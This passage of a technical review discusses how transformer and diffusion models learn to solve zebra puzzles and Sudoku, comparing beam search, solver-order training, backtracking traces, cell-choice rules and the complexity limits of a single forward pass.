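The experiment's best-known scores, 92.04% for zebra puzzles and 94.21% for Sudoku, are a little higher than those in the table because they come from beam search, which generates text by keeping several unfinished answers at once. With a beam width of 5, the program extends each of its five current answers by one token in every likely way, multiplies the token probabilities in each result to get its overall probability, and keeps the five most probable. At the end, it outputs the most probable complete answer. A beam width of 1 is the same as picking the most probable token at each step.

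Suppose the network gives cell A a probability of 0.5 as the next cell to fill, and cell B a probability of 0.4. For cell A, it then splits its probability evenly between two values, while for cell B it gives one value 0.99. The best continuation through A has a probability of 0.25, and the best one through B has about 0.40. A program that always takes the most probable token picks A before it computes the probabilities of the values. Beam search keeps both cells as candidates until it has scored their values, and then ranks B higher.

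| Beam width | Zebra cells | Zebra puzzles | Sudoku cells | Sudoku puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.63% | 91.17% | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| 3 | 96.03% | 91.83% | 96.07% | 91.36% |
| 5 | 96.26% | 92.04% | 98.03% | 94.21% |

Beam search with a width of 5 cuts the number of unsolved Sudokus by 55%, but the number of unsolved zebra puzzles by only 10%. Shah and colleagues also tried beam search on 18,000 Sudokus that Rasmus Palm and colleagues had used to test a network designed around the rows, columns and blocks of the grid. Beam search raised the transformer's score from 94.76% to 95.43%, close to the 96.6% that Palm's network scored.

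Beam search is a kind of search, but the program around the network carries it out. Unlike backtracking, it only compares probabilities. The program never checks an answer against the clues, so it can't detect a contradiction, and it can't return to an unfinished answer it has dropped. The relevant scores for what the network has learned to do by itself are 91.17% and 87.18%.

### Choosing a cell and finding its value

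Shah and colleagues divide each solving step into two parts. The network first has to find a cell it can fill, which is the "search" in their title, and then work out the cell's value.

To find out whether choosing a cell or working out its digit was harder for the Sudoku network, Shah and colleagues gave it hints. At each step, a program used the solver to find the easiest empty cell and put its row and column into the sequence, so the network only had to supply the digit. With these hints, the network trained in solver order got 99.02% of cells right, compared with 94.23% without them. The researchers conclude that the network is good at working out values and that its remaining weakness is choosing the next cell.

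In several of the individual failures they looked at, the network made its first mistake by trying to fill a difficult cell when a much easier one was available. It was more likely to overlook a cell that was easy because of its 3-by-3 block than one that was easy because of its row or column. This may be because each triplet gives the row and column, while the network has to work out the block from those. Shah and colleagues suggest adding the block number to the input, but they did not test this.

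The same hints were much less helpful to the network trained in random order, raising its cell accuracy by about three percentage points, to 54.57%. Hints about where to look are of little use when the network can't solve even the easy cells. Shah and colleagues suggest that random order makes the network spend its training on very hard deductions, which keeps it from learning the simple ones. They could not run the test on the fixed-order network because the position tokens carried no information during its training, so it would not have learned to use them.

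The hint experiment supports their conclusion for Sudoku, but the fall in wrong cells probably exaggerates how often the network picks a bad cell to fill next. One bad choice early in a puzzle can lead to twenty wrong digits, and a hint that prevents that choice prevents them all. It is also unclear whether the program corrected a wrong digit before getting the next cell from the solver. If it did, it also prevented later errors caused by wrong digits that had nothing to do with the choice of cell.

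Choosing a cell and deducing its digit are also hard to separate. A Sudoku cell is easy if its row, column and block leave only one possible digit, and checking this also reveals the digit. To choose well without the hint, the network must do some of this checking for many cells at once. The hint reduces the job to one cell and shows that the cell can be solved at this point. Some of the apparent weakness in choosing may therefore be a weakness in deducing values for fifty cells in parallel.

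Shah and colleagues report no hint experiment for zebra puzzles, and their other zebra results give less reason to think that choosing the cell is the main difficulty. Beam search, which helps when the network gives several cells similar probabilities, solves few additional zebra puzzles. The fixed-order network, which does not choose cells, solves 79% of zebra puzzles.

### Does the network need the solver's order?

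Shah and colleagues state in their abstract that training on the solver's sequence of steps is "necessary" and that transformers fail to learn Sudoku without it. The evidence for this is good for Sudoku and this type of network. Puzzle accuracy falls from 87.18% to 7.2% with a fixed order. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports a similar accuracy of 9.73% for a network of the same size without information about the order.

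For zebra puzzles, solver order helps, but the network learns a great deal without it. Two other papers support the original score of 79.36% without solver order. Kim and colleagues report 80.31%, and Patel and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, report 81.2% on the same puzzles with a 42-million-parameter network. Patel and colleagues used a fixed order that went house by house instead of attribute by attribute, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular arrangement. Both papers give the solver-order network the original score of 91.17%, or 91.2% after rounding, but they probably took that figure from Shah and colleagues instead of confirming it separately.

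Shah and colleagues think the fixed-order network does so well because many of the test puzzles are small, with three or four entities and attributes. The numbers make this doubtful. They generated equally many puzzles of each of the 16 sizes, and only four sizes have both dimensions of 3 or 4. If the test set has the same split, these make up a quarter of it. Even if the fixed-order network solved every one of them, it would still have to solve over 70% of the remaining puzzles to reach 79.36%:

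(79.36 − 25) / 75 ≈ 72%

The explanation works better if "small" includes every puzzle with at least one dimension of 3 or 4, such as three houses with six attributes. These make up three quarters of the sizes. A network that solved all of them would need to solve only about 17% of the largest puzzles, those with five or six of both, to reach the same total. So the score could come from a network that does fairly well on every size, or from one that solves almost all of the small puzzles and fails on most of the largest.

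Accuracy for each puzzle size would decide between these possibilities, but Shah and colleagues don't report it. Without it, their overall accuracy of 91% doesn't show that the network can solve any six-by-six puzzles. In an equal split among sizes, these make up one sixteenth of the puzzles, or 6.25%, so a network that failed all of them could still score 91% by solving about 97% of the rest. Still, accuracy seems more likely to decline gradually with size than to collapse suddenly.

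In one respect, the fixed-order result is more impressive than the solver-order result. A fixed-order network must start with the first attribute of the first house, even when that cell is hard, and has only the clues to work from. A solver-order network can leave a hard cell until other cells make it easy. The fixed-order network solves 79% of puzzles, so it gets the first cell right at least that often, while a random guess would be right about 24% of the time. In some puzzles a clue states the answer, though Shah and colleagues don't report how many. In the rest, the network has to carry out the whole deduction internally.

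The near-zero score for random order does not rule out some success on small puzzles. In *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, Gupta and Gupta (2025) trained a smaller network, with four layers and a width of 256, on zebra puzzles from the same source. They used random order and only three-by-three puzzles, which have nine cells to fill, and the network solved 27.9% of its test puzzles. This is compatible with the result from Shah and colleagues, because three-by-three puzzles make up a sixteenth of an equal split, and a network that solved 28% of them and nothing larger would score below 2% overall.

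Gupta and Gupta then tested whether a much weaker hint about the order could help. They continued the training with reinforcement learning, in which the network writes several answers to each puzzle and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When an answer scored only for solving the whole puzzle, accuracy rose to 32.6%. In other runs, the network also earned a small reward for filling cells at about the same point as the solver, whether or not the values were right. For each cell, this reward was

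1 / (1 + d),

where d is the number of places between the cell's position in the network's answer and its position in the solver's. The reward for the whole answer was the average over the cells. With the order reward making up 1% of the total at the start of this training, accuracy reached 36.3%. Larger shares of 5% to 25% gave between 35.2% and 35.5%.

The network never trained on answers in solver order, so even a rough score for the order seems useful. But the improvement is small and comes from single runs. Gupta and Gupta also don't report how well the same small network does when trained directly on solver order, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible gain they obtained.

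The solver's order is also only one of many good orders. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) found that an order taken from a fast solver sped up training on Sudoku, but a diffusion model in *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) solved 91.8% of its Sudokus with an order it had learned and only 76.6% with one based on human solving methods. Networks that can fill cells in any order may not need solver order at all. On the zebra puzzles of Shah and colleagues, an insertion model from Patel and colleagues solved 90.0% without solver order, and a diffusion model from Kim and colleagues solved 98.5%. Solver order is therefore necessary at most for networks that write their answer from beginning to end, and the evidence that those networks need it comes from Sudoku.

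### Limits of the experiment

The training method requires a program that can already solve the puzzles. Such programs exist for zebra puzzles and Sudoku, but for many problems nobody has a solver that can put the steps in a helpful order. Shah and colleagues describe efficiently producing training data with ordered steps as an open challenge for more general reasoning systems.

Besides the lack of backtracking, they acknowledge that the puzzles are a toy setting and that real-world planning and reasoning can be far more abstract. They did not study puzzles that involve probabilities or have no stated rules. The network also never has to invent a method, since the strategies that produced the training answers can solve every test puzzle.

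Kim and colleagues later tested this last limit on Sudoku, using about a million puzzles that the original filtering had removed because the seven strategies could not solve them. Each of these puzzles needs another strategy, backtracking, or both. The network trained in solver order solved 32.57% of them, compared with 87.18% of the puzzles that the seven strategies can solve. It can therefore solve some puzzles that the solver it learned from cannot. Kim and colleagues don't separate the puzzles that need backtracking from those that only need an unfamiliar strategy, so the score doesn't show whether the network can avoid guessing where the solver would have had to guess.

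## Training with backtracking or with a free filling order

An autoregressive network trained only on correct values has no practice in recovering from a wrong one. Researchers have tried adding wrong guesses and their reversals to the training text, so that the network learns what to do at a dead end. They have also tried letting the network compare all the empty cells before it fills one, so that it makes fewer mistakes. The evidence on backtracking comes mostly from Sudoku, while the evidence on free filling orders includes the zebra puzzles of Shah and colleagues.

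### Writing guesses into the training text

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, used the same 42-million-parameter architecture as Shah and colleagues but trained it on Sudoku transcripts that contain guesses. Their solver knows less than the Shah solver. Instead of seven strategies, it has only the two that fill a cell. It enters a digit when a cell has only one candidate left, or when a digit has only one possible place left in a row, column or block. A transcript goes as follows:

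1. The printed digits come first, then a start marker.
2. The solver fills every cell that the simple rules determine. If this completes the grid, an end marker follows.
3. Otherwise, a marker records that the rules have run out. The next token gives the number of guesses now open, and the solver then guesses a digit for one cell.
4. The solver goes back to the simple rules, and guesses again if they run out again.
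5. If it reaches a contradiction, such as a cell with no possible digit, a marker records a dead end. The solver returns to the latest guess and tries a different digit in the same cell.

In the same format, the solver would start the puzzle about the cat, the dog and the fox with a guess, because the rules alone can't place any animal. It guesses that the dog is in house 1. The cat must then be in house 2, which leaves no place next to the dog for the fox, so the solver writes a dead end. Next it tries the fox in house 1, which puts the dog in house 2 and leaves the cat only house 3, where it can't be. The solver writes a second dead end, tries the cat in house 1, fills in the dog and the fox, and finishes.

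The failed attempts stay in the input, so the network must learn to ignore everything between a guess and its dead end. The program that reads the answer takes the last digit written for each cell.

Giannoulis and colleagues changed two other things. They used one token per move instead of three, so that 375 means a 5 in row 3, column 7. They also changed the loss, because several next moves are often equally good. If the rules currently determine five cells, the usual loss rewards only the cell that the solver happened to fill next. The new loss adds up the penalties for all the valid moves:

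−Σ log p(i), summed over every valid next move *i*.

This sum is smallest when the network gives all the valid moves the same probability, so any cell that the rules can fill counts as a correct answer, whether or not the solver chose it. Both changes made the network learn the simple rules faster, but a network with the original three tokens and the usual loss also reached high accuracy eventually. The changes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the higher scores.

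A generator made the training puzzles by picking a complete grid at random and removing digits in random order, keeping any digit whose removal would allow a second solution. Training used each of the roughly 96 million puzzles only once, so the network could not improve by memorising them.

It solved 98.9% of 100,000 new puzzles from the same generator. On the Sudokus that Shah and colleagues used for testing, it solved 99.5%, compared with 87.18% for their network. Giannoulis and colleagues also tested it on the full collection of 3 million puzzles from which Shah and colleagues had selected their 1.9 million. It solved 98.9% of these, and the Shah network 67.16%. The two scores for the new network imply that it solves about 98% of the 1.1 million puzzles that the seven strategies cannot finish:

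(98.9 × 3 − 99.5 × 1.9) / 1.1 ≈ 98

The Shah network solves 32.57% of those.

Results improve even on the easier set, where the seven strategies solve every puzzle without guessing. Five of those strategies only remove candidates, and the Shah network has to carry them out without writing anything down. In the new transcripts, every digit is either a simple deduction or a guess that later steps will test, so the network can write more steps instead of making a difficult deduction.

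Some of the improvement on the full collection probably comes from the training puzzles. Rasmus Palm's network has no backtracking, but its score on random puzzles rose from 79.3% to 92.4% when Giannoulis and colleagues retrained it on their random puzzles. They didn't retrain the Shah network on the same puzzles, so it is unclear how much of that network's 32-point deficit comes from the lack of backtracking.

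Giannoulis and colleagues also tested the method on 1-in-3 SAT, in which each condition has three parts and exactly one of them must be true, and report 99.1% accuracy. The problem is NP-complete, so a program could translate zebra puzzles into it. But the score is for random instances from one generator, and a translated zebra puzzle would look quite different, so the accuracy may not carry over. Larger problems can also need far more guesses. Giannoulis and colleagues acknowledge that depth-first search, the systematic form of backtracking in their transcripts, quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

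### Looking for one good guess

In another version of the experiment, the network may make only one guess per attempt. It applies the simple rules until they make no more progress, guesses, and applies them again. If this doesn't complete the grid, it starts over with no record of the failed guess. This version solved 99.8% of random Sudokus, more than the version with unlimited guesses.

Almost every random Sudoku therefore needs at most one good guess before the simple rules can finish the grid. Giannoulis and colleagues call such a guess a backdoor. A backdoor must be correct, because the puzzle has only one solution, but some correct guesses fill only one cell and leave the rules stuck again.

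To find a backdoor in few attempts, the network needs a suitable loss. Suppose it gives the backdoors a total probability of P. Each attempt then succeeds with probability P, and the average number of attempts is 1/P. Giannoulis and colleagues train the network to minimise the logarithm of this number:

log(1/P) = −log Σ p(i), summed over every backdoor *i*.

The earlier loss added up the logarithms, while this one takes the logarithm of the sum. The difference matters when the network is unsure which guesses are backdoors. In an example adapted from the paper, the network can't tell apart a set of positions, each with ten possible guesses. In two thirds of them, guesses 1 to 9 all work, and in the rest only guess 10 works. The earlier loss favours guesses that often work, so it gives guess 10 a probability of only 1/19. The network then needs 19 attempts on average when only guess 10 works,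 and about seven on average over all positions. The new loss gives guess 10 a probability of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 among the rest, which reduces the average over all positions to two.

In the Sudoku experiment, the median number of guesses was 1.5 with the new loss and 2.2 with the earlier one. A player who knew the solution, but not which cells were backdoors, would need a median of 2.3. The network has therefore learned something about which digits will help most, as well as which are correct.

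Giannoulis and colleagues think the one-guess version scores higher because its training text contains only successful guesses, whereas transcripts with dead ends also train the network to write the guesses that led to them. But the one-guess version also has the advantage of being able to draft the whole grid before it commits to a guess. For each guess, the program adds 81 temporary positions to the input, one for each cell, and later removes them. Each position learns to predict its cell's digit, and the positions can all exchange information with one another, which normal left-to-right attention doesn't allow.

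### What imitating a search program shows

Lehnert and colleagues (*Beyond A\**, 2024) and Gandhi and colleagues (*Stream of Search*, 2024) had already trained networks on records of search. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) also used Sudoku transcripts with backtracking, and its solver made random choices so that the network could not rely on a fixed order.

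In each case, a program that can already search produces the examples. The solver of Giannoulis and colleagues chooses when to guess, which cell to guess in and when to go back. A network that copies it successfully has learned to apply the rules, notice contradictions and keep track of open guesses over a long text. This is a substantial skill, but learning it from examples doesn't show that the network would have come up with backtracking by itself. The one-guess network learned slightly more on its own, because no solver demonstrated how to rank the guesses, but a program still labelled which guesses were backdoors during training.

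A network can also copy a search program's decisions while relying on the wrong information. The decision to go back should depend only on the current state of the puzzle. If the dog is in house 1 and the cat and the fox must both be in house 2, the solver has to go back, whatever it tried earlier. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, tested whether transformers learn this. They trained networks of about 6 million parameters on solver traces for several tasks, including 3-SAT and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours.

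An outside program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote any contradiction into the input. The network only had to choose the next value to try, or go back when there was a contradiction. Networks trained on the full history could make different decisions in the same state, depending on how they had reached it. When Phua and colleagues blocked the transformer's attention to earlier decisions, it always made the same decision in the same state. The decision is easy enough that a small network given only the current state came close to a perfect score on 3-SAT.

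A simpler problem they identified is that the facts the network needs may be scattered through the text. In one test, the network had to work through a tree and go back up from a node once it had visited all *k* of its branches. If it finds each relevant fact with probability *r*, it finds all *k* of them with probability r^k, which is only about 60% when *r* is 99% and *k* is 50. Measured accuracy followed this pattern closely up to large values of *k*. A Sudoku network faces a similar problem after a few dead ends, because it has to pick out the digits that still count from among the abandoned ones.

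Despite this, the Sudoku network of Giannoulis and colleagues works very well with the full history in its input, and it does all of its own propagation. The amount of data may explain much of the difference, since Phua and colleagues used only 5,000 traces per condition and Giannoulis and colleagues used 96 million Sudokus. Still, a high score on ordinary puzzles can't rule out that the network's decisions depend partly on how it reached the current grid. A direct test would give the network the same partly filled grid after different failed guesses and check whether it makes the same decision.

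Testing whether the wrong branches in a trace help requires a comparison with traces that leave them out. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) built datasets of both kinds for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A depth-first search program solved 57% of 500,000 questions. One dataset lists every step of each search, including the failed searches. The other lists only the steps that led to a solution, so it covers only the 285,000 solved questions.

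Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of wrong branches in constructed traces. They fine-tuned general language models on these traces and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. In Arc 1D, the model must work out how to transform a one-dimensional grid.

| Task | No backtracks | Few | More | Most |
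|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (0, 1, 2, 3 backtracks) | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown (0, 1, 2, 3) | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku (0, 1, 5, 10) | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

Backtracking helped on the harder tasks, up to a point, and slightly hurt on the easiest. But the differences between specific numbers of backtracks deserve little weight. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 28.9% of the Sudokus after training with five backtracks and none after training with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a real advantage to using five.

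Researchers also disagree about whether the steps in a trace need to be valid, a question Stechly and colleagues examine in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Cai and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own incorrect attempts improved later reinforcement learning on some tasks. The model may have benefited from learning the format, even though the reasoning was wrong. This explanation doesn't work for Giannoulis and colleagues, whose program takes the last digit written for each cell in the transcript as the answer, so a wrong last digit makes the answer wrong.

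None of these studies trained a network on zebra puzzle traces with backtracking. Cai and colleagues come closest. They included zebra puzzles among the eight tasks in their reinforcement learning experiments and found that this training had clear limits on zebra puzzles and Sudoku, but they constructed backtracking traces only for the three tasks in the table. Training a network on backtracking traces for zebra puzzles would require a generator that checks only that each puzzle has a unique solution. Giannoulis and colleagues provide a library that can produce transcripts for any problem in NP.

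### Filling the cells in any order

A masked diffusion model can fill in its answer in any order. It starts with a mask in every empty cell and replaces the masks with values, one or several at a time. To train one, Kim and colleagues hide a random selection of cells in a solved puzzle, and the network predicts the hidden values from what remains visible. Its attention runs in both directions, so each position can draw on all the others.

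Training with a free filling order is demanding because the network must learn to predict missing cells from many different combinations of filled and empty ones. On a six-by-six grid, an autoregressive network with a fixed order is trained on only 36 combinations, while a diffusion model may be trained on any of 2^36, or about 69 billion. Some of these prediction tasks are easy, with only one cell missing, while others require a long chain of deductions from an almost empty grid. Kim and colleagues showed, under standard conjectures, that for some kinds of artificial data no efficient algorithm can solve many of these tasks, even though filling the positions in the right order is easy.

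When it solves a puzzle, however, the model can avoid the hard tasks. One forward pass gives a probability for every value in every empty cell, and a simple program uses these to choose where to write. Kim and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the cell:

- choose at random;
- choose the cell whose most likely value has the highest probability;
- choose the cell with the largest margin between its two most likely values.

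Suppose that in one cell the network gives two values probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, and in another it gives one value 0.45 and no other value more than 0.10. The probability rule picks the first cell, although its top two probabilities are nearly equal, while the margin rule picks the second.

The table shows the results on the zebra puzzles of Shah and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Choice of cell | Puzzles solved |
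|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 42 million | fixed order | 80.31% |
| Autoregressive | 42 million | learned from solver order | 91.17% |
| Masked diffusion | 19 million | random | 76.9% |
| Masked diffusion | 19 million | highest probability | 98.5% |
| Masked diffusion | 19 million | largest margin | 98.3% |

The diffusion results all come from the same training method and differ only in how the next cell to fill is chosen. Choosing by probability instead of at random reduces the share of unsolved puzzles from 23.1% to 1.5%. Most of the failures under random choice therefore happened because the network had to fill a cell too early, not because the puzzle was too hard for it.

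### Better orders for Sudoku

The rule for choosing a cell seemed to matter much more on Sudoku. Kim and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model solved 6.88% of puzzles with random choice, 18.51% with the probability rule and 89.49% with the margin rule. They attributed the margin rule's advantage over the probability rule to cells in which two digits are almost equally likely.

Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, found a different cause for the probability rule's low score, the random noise that Kim and colleagues had added to the scores used to choose the cell. Without noise, the probability rule did slightly better on Sudoku than the margin rule, with 92.63% against 92.18%. With noise, the probability rule fell to 18.71%, while the margin rule fell only to 91.53%. The noise may do less damage to the margin rule because when the model splits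 its probability almost evenly between two digits, the cell's margin is near 0 but its highest probability is still about 0.5.

Mohamud and colleagues also trained a small network, with about 50,000 parameters, to choose the cells. It learns to pick cells where the diffusion model is likely to be right. This raised the Sudoku score to 93.79% without changing the diffusion model.

They then tested a perfect choice of cells, using a program that knew the solution and always picked the cells where the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. With this help, the same model solved every puzzle, so at each stage it had evidently been right about at least some of the empty cells. A better order could therefore in principle prevent all of the remaining failures. However, the test doesn't show that a program could identify those cells without knowing the solution, since picking only cells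 where the model is right also hides its mistakes.

Part of the gap comes from filling several cells at once. The main Sudoku tests used 20 steps for puzzles with 50 or more empty cells, so the model had to fill two or three cells per step. With 100 steps, the learned order came close to the perfect one.

Order matters less on small 3-SAT problems with nine variables, where Mohamud and colleagues solved 87.2% with a random order, 89.0% with the learned order and 93.9% with an order chosen using the solution. Even that order left 6% of the problems unsolved, so the model must also be making wrong deductions.

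The best order for a network may differ from the best order for a person. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, an order based on human solving methods did about five percentage points worse on Sudoku than an order based on the model's confidence. A human method may call for a cell that is easy in theory but hard for the particular network. A learned order did best, and it tended to begin with cells that had only one possible digit.

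Information about order can also help during training, even if the model can choose its own order when solving a puzzle. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sorted Sudoku cells by how soon a solver could fill them and built this order into the diffusion process. Accuracy rose most on the hardest cells, by up to 8%.

### Revising cells that are already full

The masked diffusion models described so far never change a cell once they have filled it. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (Kathuria and Kumar, 2026) applies Glauber dynamics, which can revise filled cells, to the same zebra puzzles. The method comes from statistical physics, where it updates one part of a system at a time while holding the others fixed. The network first drafts a complete answer, then goes through the cells in a preset order, masking each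 one and predicting it again from the rest of the grid.

A 21-million-parameter network solved 94.1% of the puzzles with one round of revision and 98.7% with three. The latter is practically the same as the 98.5% from masked diffusion, although the network never chooses which cell to fill next. It can tolerate a bad order because it gets several chances to correct the results. Three rounds take about four times as many forward passes as the draft alone.

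This kind of revision differs from backtracking, in which a solver records a guess, looks for a contradiction and returns to an earlier state. The network only checks whether each value fits the others, and a group of wrong values may fit one another well. If two houses have each other's colours, for example, changing only one of them gives two houses the same colour. Kathuria and Kumar think their network got stuck in this way on Sudoku, where revising one cell at a time worked poorly, so they masked six cells at once and predicted one of them. The Sudoku score was 42.26% after one round and 91.82% after three. For zebra puzzles, masking a single cell was enough.

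### Is the order or the deduction to blame?

The autoregressive network trained in solver order solves 91.2% of the zebra puzzles, and the best masked diffusion result is 98.5%. The filling order is a likely explanation for the difference, because the diffusion model does better only when it can choose which cells to fill. When neither network can choose, the diffusion model solves 76.9% and the autoregressive network about 80%.

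The solver-order network can also choose which cell to fill, but it chooses before predicting the value. The diffusion model predicts a value for every empty cell and then chooses one to fill. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because beam search, which compares several cells together with their values, raised the autoregressive network's zebra score by no more than one percentage point.

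A comparison under random order also suggests that the diffusion model is better at deduction. The autoregressive network that Shah and colleagues trained in random order solved almost no zebra puzzles, while the diffusion model solved 76.9% when it filled cells in random order. Both had to fill arbitrary cells in partly filled grids. The diffusion model has two-way attention, learns from all the hidden cells at once, and doesn't have to predict which cell comes next. Any of these differences could have helped it learn the rules of the puzzles.

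*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage of diffusion models on Sudoku to two-way attention. Its evidence is weak because it compares large language models that differ in much more than attention, and it tests them on only 100 puzzles. But a free filling order isn't enough by itself. The insertion model from Patel and colleagues can also place tokens anywhere, yet did slightly worse on the zebra puzzles than the autoregressive network with solver order.

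The order therefore explains nearly all of the diffusion model's failures under random choice, but how much of the autoregressive network's 7-point deficit it explains is not yet known. Repeating Shah and colleagues' Sudoku hint experiment on zebra puzzles could help to settle this. If a program chose each cell for the autoregressive network to fill and the score rose from 91% to about 98%, the main problem would be the choice of cell, whereas little change would mean it was the network's deductions. Training a network with two-way attention to follow the solver's order would separate the effect of attention from that of free choice.

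A good order also can't do everything that backtracking does. On the Sudokus that the seven strategies cannot solve, Kim and colleagues got 49.88% from masked diffusion with the margin rule, compared with 32.57% for the solver-order network. The results of Giannoulis and colleagues imply roughly 98% for their backtracking network, but it had an advantage because it was the only one of the three trained on puzzles this hard. Still, a model that cannot revise its cells has to fill each one correctly the first time, and in some puzzles it will reach a point where no remaining cell is easy. The Shah zebra puzzles always have an easy cell left, and Kim and colleagues did not test their model on zebra puzzles that sometimes don't.

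## Testing whether the model searches or matches patterns

A network's high score on new puzzles from the generator that produced its training data doesn't show how it gets its answers. Shah and colleagues place their work in a debate about whether language models reason or use something more brittle that resembles it. They cite *Faith and Fate* by Dziri and colleagues, which found language models unreliable on multi-digit multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and dynamic programming. They also cite work by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which models failed standard planning problems when the terminology changed.

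An experimenter can find out what a network is doing by running a shifted test, which uses puzzles that differ from the training puzzles in a chosen way. The test is useful if the possible explanations for the original score predict different results on it.

### Five explanations for a high score

The network may be recalling a similar puzzle. This is most plausible for famous puzzles and very small grids, and very unlikely for a new six-by-six puzzle, whose answer has almost certainly never appeared in training.

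A model that solves logic-grid puzzles may be using a shortcut, a regularity that holds for puzzles from one generator but isn't a rule of the puzzle. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an older benchmark. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three commands of a certain kind, so a model could answer without working out the shape.

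The model may be propagating constraints. It may also be backtracking in its written output, as the Sudoku network of Giannoulis and colleagues does. The zebra network of Shah and colleagues can't backtrack because its answer format doesn't let it withdraw a value.

Finally, the model may be searching inside a single forward pass, leaving no trace of the alternatives in its output. In the puzzle about the cat, the dog and the fox, a network could check all six arrangements against the three clues at once and keep the one that fits.

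The table shows what each explanation predicts when one feature of the puzzles changes and the rest stay the same.

| Explanation | Larger grids | Longer deductions | New mix of clues | Irrelevant clues | Renamed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of similar puzzles | Falls to chance | No effect if the puzzle is familiar | Falls sharply | Falls | Falls sharply |
| Shortcuts tied to the generator | Falls if the regularity depends on size | Little effect | Falls sharply | Falls, especially if every training clue was needed | Little effect |
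| Constraint propagation | Falls gradually | Falls as more steps must fit into one pass | Little effect, except on puzzles that need a guess | Little effect | No effect |
| Backtracking in the output | Longer answers, then failure at the length limit | Longer answers | Longer answers, but still solves puzzles that need a guess | Little effect | No effect |
| Search inside one pass | Falls steeply as the alternatives multiply | Little effect if the alternatives are few | Little effect if the alternatives are few | Little effect | No effect |

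These are predictions for a network that uses one method and has no other weaknesses. A real network may recall some cells and deduce others. It may also deduce well but misread a long or unfamiliar input, which would lower its score for a reason that isn't in the table. Each shifted test therefore needs a control for length, wording and format.

Propagation and internal search are the hardest to tell apart. The best puzzles for distinguishing them are small grids that require long chains of deductions. Long chains should make a puzzle hard for a network that propagates step by step, but should not affect one that checks all the arrangements in parallel.

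An "irrelevant" clue may be about something outside the grid, such as the weather, or it may state a fact about the grid that the other clues already imply. In the puzzle about Ali, Rose and Randy, "the beer drinker does not live in the gold house" is a clue of the second kind. Such a clue can only help a solver that propagates constraints.

### How much can one forward pass do?

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that a network can do all of its propagation in one pass. The argument has three premises.

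1. A forward pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a constant-depth threshold circuit can do anything that one pass of a transformer can. Such a circuit consists of gates that count their active inputs and compare the total with a fixed number. One gate could, for example, detect that at least five of six houses are ruled out for the cat. A circuit for longer inputs may have many more gates, but not more layers of them. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have few digits, growing only with the logarithm of the input length.
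2. Propagation is sequential in the worst case. Kasif (1986), in *On the Parallel Complexity of Some Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved that it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory can translate every other problem in P into it.
3. Some problems in P are beyond constant-depth threshold circuits. Complexity theorists widely believe this but have not proved it.

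If all three are true, no fixed-depth transformer can propagate correctly in one pass on puzzles of every size. If one could, a constant-depth circuit could solve every problem in P by first translating the problem into propagation.

Kasif's proof shows where the long sequences come from. He starts with a set of facts and rules, such as "P is true if Q and R are true", and asks whether a given statement follows. He turns each statement into a variable with two candidates, "proved" and "unproved". The constraints allow "unproved" for P only while at least one of Q and R can still be "unproved". Propagation first removes "unproved" from the facts, then from any statement whose conditions have all lost it, and so on. Each elimination is one step of a logical proof, so a chain of a hundred rules becomes a chain of a hundred eliminations. Kasif showed that one check may depend on the result of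 another, which limits how much parallel machines can speed up propagation. Computer scientists had expected propagation to run well on them because each check involves only two variables.

Writing down intermediate steps relaxes the limit. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Proofs of this kind typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer. The transformer carries out one machine step at a time and writes the machine's state and memory contents into the text as it goes (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

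### Why the limit says little about a six-by-six grid

The theorem is about what happens as puzzles grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve small instances of the same problems. A six-by-six grid starts with 216 candidates and ends with 36, so propagation has to remove 180, and it can remove many at once. The theorem doesn't establish whether eight layers are enough to do this.

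Kasif's proof also allows any table of compatible pairs as a constraint. Zebra puzzles have only a few clue types and a uniqueness rule, and he didn't show that propagation is P-complete for them.

A network can also avoid a long chain of deductions if the grid is small enough. For a three-by-three puzzle, it could count how many clues each of the 216 possible grids violates, then choose the grid that violates none. This takes a few layers, no matter how many steps a person would need. But the network must be wider when there are more possible grids, which makes this method infeasible for a six-by-six puzzle.

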